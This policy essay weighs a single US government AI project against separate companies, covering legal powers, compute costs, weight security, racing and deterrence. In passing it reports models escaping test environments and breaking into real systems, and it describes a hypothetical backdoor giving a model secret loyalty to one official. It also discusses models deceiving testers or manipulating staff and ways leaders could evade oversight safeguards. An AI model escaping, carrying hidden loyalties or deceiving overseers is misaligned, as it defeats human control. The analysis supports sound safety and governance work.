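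The Pentagon went on to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In August, a California judge found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label two to one in a related case on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The August ruling was still in effect after the appeals decision (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Both decisions are about the label, so they leave open how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

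A government threat can work even if no court rules on it. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum ran out. He also points out that the government contradicted itself by treating Anthropic's technology as both a supply chain risk and so essential that the state had to compel access to it.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. They evidently remained in use after that, because Trump invoked the Act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the Act to 2031, set terms for using it to buy shares in companies, and confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That last limit might not restrain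 a determined president much, since a national emergency declared by the president would qualify.

### Merger and nationalisation

A single government project could begin with the companies' consent, as *Situational Awareness* predicts, or the government could make it very hard for them to work outside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might use Title I to do this. Title I lets the president control the distribution of scarce resources that national defence requires. If he assigned enough of the country's computing power to one project, nobody else would have the chips to train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders and their existing weights, but they could not build competitive successors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that whether a president could do this in practice is disputed, especially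 without the support of Congress or the courts.

She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes rules for stopping one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model. Technical staff and project leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, work could continue only after the developers had made a case that the next stage was safe. Without such a law, the president and his appointees would probably decide whether to stop.

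Full nationalisation would give the state the weights, the release decision and the power to stop. Ackerman (2026) argued for it on November 2 in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He considers AI a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of a few very rich men, and sees control of it as a matter of popular sovereignty. Some readers had taken an earlier column of his as a call for a bailout, and one pointed out that France paid huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

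The Act in its present form is a poor fit for that purpose. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, in Title II, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president could not easily claim the power without a statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. That could mean paying $852 billion for OpenAI alone, based on its March valuation.

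The purchase would also be less durable than the factories at Oak Ridge, because the government would get the weights, chips and buildings, but the researchers could resign.

### What the money would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could train if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. It puts peak Manhattan Project spending at 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and spending in the Apollo years at 0.8%, or $244 billion. The Apollo share is twice the one Levin and Maas used, apparently because it counts NASA's whole budget.

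For the larger budget, they assumed three years of spending, with 80% of the money going on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. A dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chips performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. They then assumed a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips achieving 40% of their top speed. A final factor of two reflects a switch to less precise, faster arithmetic:

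0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

A second method, which projected Nvidia's sales and assumed the project would pool most of the country's chips, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which would be about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

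But companies were going to spend most of the money in this estimate anyway. Berg and Ho projected that American purchases of AI hardware would average around $230 billion a year without a national project, close to the Apollo budget. Private spending has since gone far beyond that. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year.

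| | $ billion | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, headline figure | 5 | 0.02% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to 2025 | 122 | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to 2025 | 244 | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | 740 | 2.4% |

All four shares are based on a 2025 economy of about $30.5 trillion, the size that Berg and Ho's figures imply. The last row somewhat overstates AI investment, since the companies also build warehouses and offices, and some of the building is abroad. But it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. Even if only half of the $740 billion were for AI in the United States, it would be three times the Manhattan Project's peak.

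A new government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore add about a sixth to what these four companies already spend. Pooling their existing chips would do more. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Pooling requires legal authority or the companies' agreement more than money, and the customers who now use those chips would lose access to them.

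A project this size would also need the companies' data centres. According to Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026), the Energy Department's supercomputers use about 230 megawatts in total. Berg and Ho's training run would need 7,400 megawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They estimate that gas plants for it might cost only about $8 billion, a small part of the budget. Getting turbines and grid connections quickly would be harder, and a priority rating could help more with that than a subsidy. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could requisition electricity from existing plants under the Defense Production Act, but this is doubtful because the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953.

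An increase in compute would not bring an equally large gain in ability. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that these take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan might prompt a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

Public money could make the most difference where companies see little profit. A few billion dollars can do a lot to collect scientific data, give university researchers access to compute, or repair old software that nobody is paid to maintain. Genesis already does some of the first two. If private investment collapsed, the government could also matter a great deal as a buyer. A multiyear contract like the one the commission proposed would keep data centres and research teams in business, and if the government were their main customer, it could demand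 much more say over weights and release than it can today.

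## Would one project be faster, safer or harder to steal from?

The fullest case for a single government project is still "The Project", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. He offers it mainly as a forecast. Once officials see what advanced AI can do, he expects the US government to take charge of it "one way or another". He also thinks that it should, and his reasons come down to four claims:

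1. The most advanced AI will decide which countries are militarily powerful.
2. Private companies cannot keep their models and methods from a hostile state.
3. Competition pushes companies to neglect safety.
4. A project with everyone's chips and researchers would get far enough ahead of rivals to slow down when safety required it.

The case for a government project depends most on the claim about theft. Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is, in a sense, "sufficient to necessitate the government project". If a rival can copy the finished model, the developer loses its lead, and its safety precautions stop mattering because the thief can run the model without them. But the claim about military power must also be true, because otherwise a government would have no more reason to take over AI than any other large industry.

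He is "not confident that a government project would be competent", but thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse. He doesn't insist on nationalisation. The project might be a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site and senior officials who need Senate confirmation.

### The forecasts so far

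Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions for specific years have held up well. He expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion by July 2026. That year, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

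He also expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. Something close to that happened in the summer of 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their test environments and some broke into real systems while pursuing a task, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

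He thought people in Washington would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The U.S.-China commission raised the idea sooner, in November 2024. Federal agencies have since become much more forceful with AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts.

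Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as predicting that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026. This is hard to check because a successful theft may never become public. American agencies have publicly described a kind of copying that doesn't require stealing a model's weights. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory, accuses six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024 and training their own models on them. The developers allegedly used shared subscriptions and chains of proxies to get around bans on Chinese customers.

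The main forecast, that the project would be under way by "late 26/27/28", has not come true yet. The leading companies have not merged, and their researchers have not moved to a secure site. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, after raising $81 billion. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a column published on October 30, called for nationalisation, which had not yet happened.

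The period covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction has only just begun, so it's too early to call him wrong. But he called the project "the only plausible response" to the kind of shocks he predicted. Some of those have now happened, and the government has so far responded with orders, contracts and research grants.

### Buying weapons without owning the industry

The government would not necessarily have to run AI development even if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war and that the whole American arsenal could be obsolete by the early 2030s. Armies have depended on electricity for a century, since every tank and missile factory needs it, and private companies supply most of it in the United States. Governments also bought steel, explosives and computers without taking over the industries that made them. A state can build a stealth bomber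 with engines and metals from commercial suppliers and keep only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state controls.

Aschenbrenner's own examples fit this pattern. He points out that Boeing built the B-29 bomber, a more expensive programme than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned to build airliners. The Air Force bought its aircraft from several competing companies without having to merge them.

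How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how much of the military value is already in the general model. If a model is only useful to an army with secret data, special tools and trained staff, the government can guard those and leave the model to the market. That seems true of planning supplies or sorting satellite pictures. It isn't true of hacking, because Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, could already hack on its own, and a rival who stole its weights would have had that ability the same day.

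So the reply fails for some of the models that governments worry about most. That is a reason to guard those models' weights very closely, but it doesn't show whether doing so requires a merger.

Some people think a merger is inevitable, so it's better to plan for a good one early. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, agrees in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that early would be better if a merger were inevitable, but doubts that it is. One argument for a merger being inevitable is that training runs will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought answers that two developers can both survive if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, because each could cover its costs with half the revenue. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

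It would be harder to deal with a company whose AI sped up the company's research so much that nobody could catch up. Forethought thinks a government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (raw computing power, adjusted for better methods). These rules would be drastic, and a company that far ahead would have a lot of influence over whether anyone enforced them. Still, they give a government options besides owning the leader or ignoring it.

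### Competition and safety

Aschenbrenner objects that the companies are start-ups with ordinary commercial incentives. Even if most of them wanted to slow down for safety, at least one might not, and the others would have to keep up or fall behind. Merging them into one project would remove this domestic pressure.

He doesn't think regulation could do the same, because he expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to act on unclear evidence, so a regulator that spends years writing safety standards would be useless.

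Forethought thinks a merger would reduce racing less than one might expect, because teams inside one project can still race each other. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. So the fair comparison is between a merged project and several regulated companies, not unregulated ones.

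In one test case, Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He cited security and alignment, and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

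A private company can therefore give up some of its lead voluntarily, even in the middle of a race. But this delay was short, and Amodei doesn't expect voluntary delays to be enough. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until safeguards catch up. Johnson adds that he does not intend to let competitors overtake his company. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's view of the problem, though Aschenbrenner proposes a merger instead of a law.

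The disagreement is mainly about speed. The head of a single project could stop a training run in an afternoon, while a regulator would need legal powers, its own experts and access to each company's results before the emergency began. Some of that access already exists. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". If governments set up such arrangements in advance, a regulator could act within days, and there would be much less reason to merge the projects for safety. If they don't, Aschenbrenner's fear looks reasonable. Neither a single project nor a regulator would do anything about a race with China.

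### RAND's five security levels

People who work on whether companies can keep their models from spies mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
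|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
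| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; background checks on investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defence |

A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers in question. The standard for SL5, the highest level, is weaker, requiring only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops them.

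Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect, because they are a single very large file. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which would give guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this limit would be extremely useful, while others said it wouldn't work and would get in the way of ordinary customers.

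RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery, and finding a copy of the weights that someone forgot to protect. A cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a disgruntled cleaner could still steal the model from a company with excellent software security.

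In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. The main difficulty is that companies earn money from a model by connecting it to the internet, while SL5 requires the weights to stay disconnected except when the model is serving users. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about the higher security levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state attacker.

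### Where developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She co-leads a task force that is trying to make SL5 available to American companies. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with a few SL4-type measures, such as letting machines run only approved programs. Both estimates are informed outside judgements, because companies don't publish enough for anyone to check them.

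The developers have also had security failures. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and, later that month, the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected defenders, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. Being able to use the model gave them much less than having its weights would have, but they still got around Anthropic's restrictions on who could use it.

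*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, notes that in August one part of the company's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. When Amodei delayed training in November, he listed "the security guarding its model weights" as one of the two things he wanted to improve.

So the leading companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs already. That may be true, but the public record doesn't establish it. Most specialists do agree with Aschenbrenner's narrower claim that today's companies can't withstand a top-priority state attack by themselves.

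Aschenbrenner may still be too hopeful about timing. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a list of 43 requirements for AI data centres, aims at that level of protection by 2028 or 2029, and says work on buildings, hardware and staff has to start years ahead. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029. A government project that began tomorrow would face the same construction schedule as everyone else, so it might well have its most valuable model before it had a secure place to store it.

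### Whether a merger would stop theft

Other things being equal, Forethought expects one project to be better protected than several companies, because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend each one, and access to the government's security experts.

But a national project would be an obvious target, and foreign intelligence services would probably put more effort into it than into any one company. They might also attack earlier, before the defences were finished. Some of the risk also depends on the total number of people and buildings. If three companies merged and kept all their staff, a foreign service would have just as many people to bribe as before, and any one of them might now give it access to all three companies' secrets.

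Forethought distinguishes between weaker and stronger attackers. Better security stops the weaker ones first, so a merger would probably make it less likely that a criminal group or a small state stole the weights. China is among the most capable attackers and is the one a merger would provoke most. A merger is therefore a more convincing answer to the spread of dangerous models in general than to China, the rival Aschenbrenner has most in mind.

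Government secrecy also has a mixed record. RAND's examples of serious breaches include some at American intelligence agencies, and Groves lost the design of the implosion bomb to spies despite all his secrecy rules.

AI researchers might also be unable to work under such rules. Thiergart thinks American security clearances take too long for the industry, which relies heavily on foreign staff it cannot replace. She also thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much. Aschenbrenner, who ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends", seems to expect researchers to move to a remote site. Thiergart doubts that engineers would move to one next to the data centres, because "none of them want to do that".

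Thiergart agrees with him that industry can't reach SL5 without the government, but her proposals would keep the companies separate. The government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level, and have its intelligence agencies test their defences. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a similar plan for a national sprint towards SL5. Forethought suggests that the government could simply require strong security and leave the companies to pay for it, which they might do given how much money is at stake.

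The security case for merging depends on whether the government could protect one developer but not three or four. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't protect several, but admits that its staff are not security experts. The best argument for merging is probably that few people have experience defending against top intelligence services, and isolated data centres take years to build. If there are only enough of these people and data centres for one site by 2028, the government would have to choose which developer to protect, and a merger would be one way to choose.

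A project could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the ideas behind its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, examines methods for improving models, which can leak through a few lines of code or a remark over dinner. Its highest levels of protection require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A government project could impose these measures more easily than a company that has to compete for staff, but they would slow research.

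The other is distillation. A merged project could end it by refusing to sell access to its best models, but so could an order forbidding private companies to sell access to theirs. Either way, the public would lose the use of those models. If the merged project kept selling access as the companies do now, rivals could keep copying its models.

### Six months of lead, and how to lose it

Pooling the country's chips is the part of the plan that would most directly speed up a project. Berg and Ho calculated that it could bring progress forward by about a year. The following example assumes half that, to allow for the time a merger would take.

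Suppose that without a merger, the leading American company would have a dangerously capable model in 18 months and its Chinese rival would have one three months later, which is about the gap Raschka found between public models. A merged project that gained six months would finish in month 12, nine months ahead of its Chinese rival.

| | American model ready | Rival has an equal model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
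| Separate companies, no theft | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Separate companies, theft after one month | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Merged project, no response and no theft | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| Merged project; rival speeds up by four months | Month 12 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| The same, with two months lost to bureaucracy | Month 14 | Month 17 | 3 months |
| Merged project, theft after one month | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |

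If *r* is the number of months by which the rival speeds up, *b* the months lost to bureaucracy, and *t* the time until a theft, the rule behind the table is

lead = whichever is smaller, (3 + 6 − *b* − *r*) or *t*.

Without theft, the merger lengthens the lead only if *b* and *r* add up to less than six months. Forethought thinks they could quite possibly add up to more. A single project would probably have more paperwork and fewer independent ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster. It might even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Nobody has good estimates for any of these effects, and a formal race model would let the rival choose its own speed instead of fixing it at four months.

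In the fifth row, the lead is back to its original length, but both the Americans and the rival have the dangerous model four months sooner, so everyone has four fewer months to prepare.

The rows on theft show why security matters more than chips in this argument. If spies can take the model after a month, pooling compute adds nothing to the lead and only makes the danger arrive half a year sooner. If the companies stay separate but become secure, the lead grows from one month to three. It reaches nine months only if they both pool compute and become secure, and the rival doesn't react. The table slightly exaggerates the damage from theft, because China has fewer chips and could run fewer copies of a stolen model.

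The nine-month lead gives the Americans time to test the finished model directly, but it doesn't add nine months before dangerous AI exists. The rival still gets there in month 21, as it would have anyway, and the Americans lose six months of preparation before their own model exists. That is a good trade if most useful safety work needs the actual model, but a bad one if the work has to be done beforehand, for example because the model might deceive its testers or escape.

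They would also have to use the time for safety. Aschenbrenner himself describes a scenario in which the alignment tests look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. In the fifth row of the table, that delay would use up the entire lead. A project with a nine-month lead could take the delay and still be ahead, which is why Forethought accepts that speeding up early could lead to less racing later.

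But Forethought also warns that a government that set up a project to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because work continued at full speed even after the Allies learned that Germany was far from building a bomb.

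## Who would control a single project, and how rivals would respond

A project that was nine months ahead of China would be at least as far ahead of everyone in the United States outside it. Its critics therefore worry about what American officials might do with the most capable model in the world, and about whether foreign governments would let them finish building it.

### Fewer people to notice abuse

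Forethought leans against merging AI efforts into a single project, mainly because that project would hold so much power. Its researchers call this a best guess and say they are very uncertain.

They expect that few people outside the project would be able to catch it misbehaving. If a company today trained its model to favour the company's interests, researchers at competing companies would have the skill to notice and a commercial reason to tell people. After a merger, most of those researchers would have the same employer, and probably the same secrecy rules.

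A single project would make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in a model. Suppose a few people at the project trained the model to work normally for every government department, but to obey one official whenever he used a certain phrase. The model could pass its ordinary tests because the testers wouldn't know the phrase. With several developers, an outside expert might discover the loyalty, and a suspicious department could switch to another company's model.

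The public would probably get worse AI, too. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models early and cheaply, but a single project could keep its best model to itself for years without losing a customer. Forethought thinks this matters a great deal because it expects future models to give people far more power over their own lives than today's chatbots do. For example, a newspaper investigating the project might have to use a much weaker model than the project's own lawyers had.

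A merger would also let the president supervise AI development closely, which a president has too little time to do across several companies. The project would gain access to government money and intelligence services, and the government would gain a developer that could not refuse its terms. Anthropic had its own revenue and lawyers when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and it won one of its two court cases. An employee of a state project who objected to the same terms could resign, but the project would keep the model.

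Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner's own argument supports this worry. He wants America to win partly because superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. If so, an American monopoly on superintelligence could do the same for a dictator at home.

### The power that executives already have

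Supporters of a government project can answer that a few executives, such as the head of OpenAI, already have this kind of power and, unlike a president, can't be voted out. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly notes that a handful of technology companies already pose this risk.

This is a good argument about legitimacy, but Forethought is more concerned with the number of separate developers. An executive who misuses a model has competitors who would like to expose him, customers who can leave, and a government that can prosecute him. A president in charge of the only project would have no domestic competitors and would appoint the prosecutors.

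The supporters' answer gets much stronger if one company pulls far ahead. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the government running the public one would at least have to face elections. Forethought accepts that a merger would add less danger if power was going to concentrate anyway. In November 2026, no company was far ahead in publicly available models, and the best ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within eight points of each other on Epoch AI's index.

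Adam Thierer would object to a project even if nobody abused it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets reveal what works because many companies try different things and most fail. Under state control, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech. He would address AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

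The Manhattan Project is a good example for Thierer, because its engineers settled too early on a poor centrifuge design and missed the best way to enrich uranium. But his argument applies less well to government shareholdings and profit-sharing, which he treats as milder forms of the same mistake, because a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would not be choosing the company's research. Markets are also better at finding products that customers want than at preventing harm to people who aren't customers, so his case depends heavily on whether the general rules he prefers would be strong enough to prevent that harm.

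### Seven safeguards for a state project

Forethought suggests some ways to make a single project less dangerous. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could also ban the project from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But a later government could reverse these rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers or go out of business. Forethought asks what would "concretely" stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

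Hastings-Woodhouse offers a much more detailed design, with seven safeguards. She meant them mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, and says that concentration of power deserves serious attention but is beyond the scope of her proposals. Project leaders who wanted to escape control could probably get around each safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it would work | How leaders might get around it |
|---|---|---|
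| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities at set times and whenever they appear; a panel hears anonymous objections | Classify the reports and overrule the panel |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer halts need senior approval | End the halt quickly and move the employee elsewhere |
| Board | Experts with powers from Congress approve or reject each major step | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
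| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general checks compliance; a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe | Dismiss the inspector or withhold information |
| Geopolitics division | People who don't build the models track foreign progress and plan for crises, including a coup inside the project | Put allies in charge of it |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an AI treaty | Cut its funding |
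| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AI systems may do and how much they may speed up research | Raise the limits in an emergency |

The board is the most important safeguard, because several of the others depend on it. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department has to answer that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding, and she wants the project to need a supermajority vote from the board before it starts using a new model internally.

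A law like this would let someone sue if the project went ahead without approval. The case would probably involve secret evidence and could take months while the project continued. Presidents can also remove the officials who are supposed to oversee them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, and in June he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model.

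The board might also have no grounds to reject a model that reliably obeyed a would-be dictator. She wants the board to judge only technical safety, so that it doesn't gain too much power itself, and such a model could be technically safe.

The pause rules might work better, at least early on. An employee who saw something alarming would tell one designated colleague, who could stop the training run immediately. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and the board would make the final decision if nobody settled the matter sooner. Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop it.

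This safeguard depends on people doing the research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. If the project let AI systems do most of its research without that checking, few employees would know enough to pull the cord. Her limit on automated research would therefore also protect the other safeguards, but leaders would face the most pressure to lift it when a rival seemed close.

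She also wants the government to develop chips that refuse to run forbidden computations or stop working without a valid licence, which might be harder to evade. She intends them to enforce treaties between countries, but they could also restrain a project at home. If Congress put a body outside the president's control in charge of the licences, the project would need that body's approval to keep training. RAND expects such chips to take several years to develop, so an early project would have to do without them.

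Congress would have the most influence over a project at the beginning, when it still needed congressional funding and a large human staff. Safeguards left out of the founding law would be much harder to add once the project had a model that could replace most of that staff.

### Why rivals might attack the project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that Beijing or Moscow could see even a well-governed American project as a mortal threat, and that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke countermeasures from other countries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

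A rival government would fear that the Americans might use a superintelligence to build weapons that made the rival's nuclear deterrent useless, or might lose control of it and endanger the rival's people along with everyone else. Few rivals would believe an American promise to use the system peacefully, and such a promise would not prevent a loss of control anyway. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it finished.

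One might expect the fear of a shared disaster to make everybody slow down, as the fear of nuclear war has discouraged attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why it might not. Suppose a country is considering a surprise nuclear attack. With probability π, it destroys the enemy's weapons and gains *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The attack has a fixed cost, *I*. The country breaks even when

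π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

so it needs a gain of at least

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If π is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the gain has to be at least 910. If the damage from retaliation doubles to 200, the gain has to be at least 1,810, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

In the model's AI race, a country that holds back is no safer, because its rival can go ahead and cause the same disaster. Each country faces the same risk of losing *D* in a disaster whether it races or waits, so *D* gives neither side a reason to stop, however large it is.

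The assumption that waiting makes no difference is too strong for a country with a long lead, because waiting could delay the danger for as long as the lead lasted. The assumption is more realistic when the rival is only three months behind.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter countries from racing with the threat that rivals will disable any aggressive bid for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

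Rivals would start with mild measures and escalate only if those failed. They might first sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting a training run, and then move on to open cyberattacks. After that they could bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The racing country would have a chance to back down at each stage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are realistic because AI projects are easy to damage. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a country can't easily hide them underground. The supply of advanced chips is also fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

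They want governments to make the arrangement safer by discussing which activities would provoke an attack and by gradually opening their data centres to inspection. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, doubts that this limit would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI argues that a rival who waited for fully autonomous research would be reacting at the last possible moment. Developers could also approach the limit in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of automated research may already be visible in developers' use of AI to write their code.

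Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, autonomous AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They add that a limit can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. That is a fair point about threats in general, but a government would notice a power cut, whereas it might not know that a foreign laboratory had handed its research over to AI.

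AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues mainly that countries will find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI adds that the plan is partly circular, because countries are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but poor visibility still makes MAIM less reliable.

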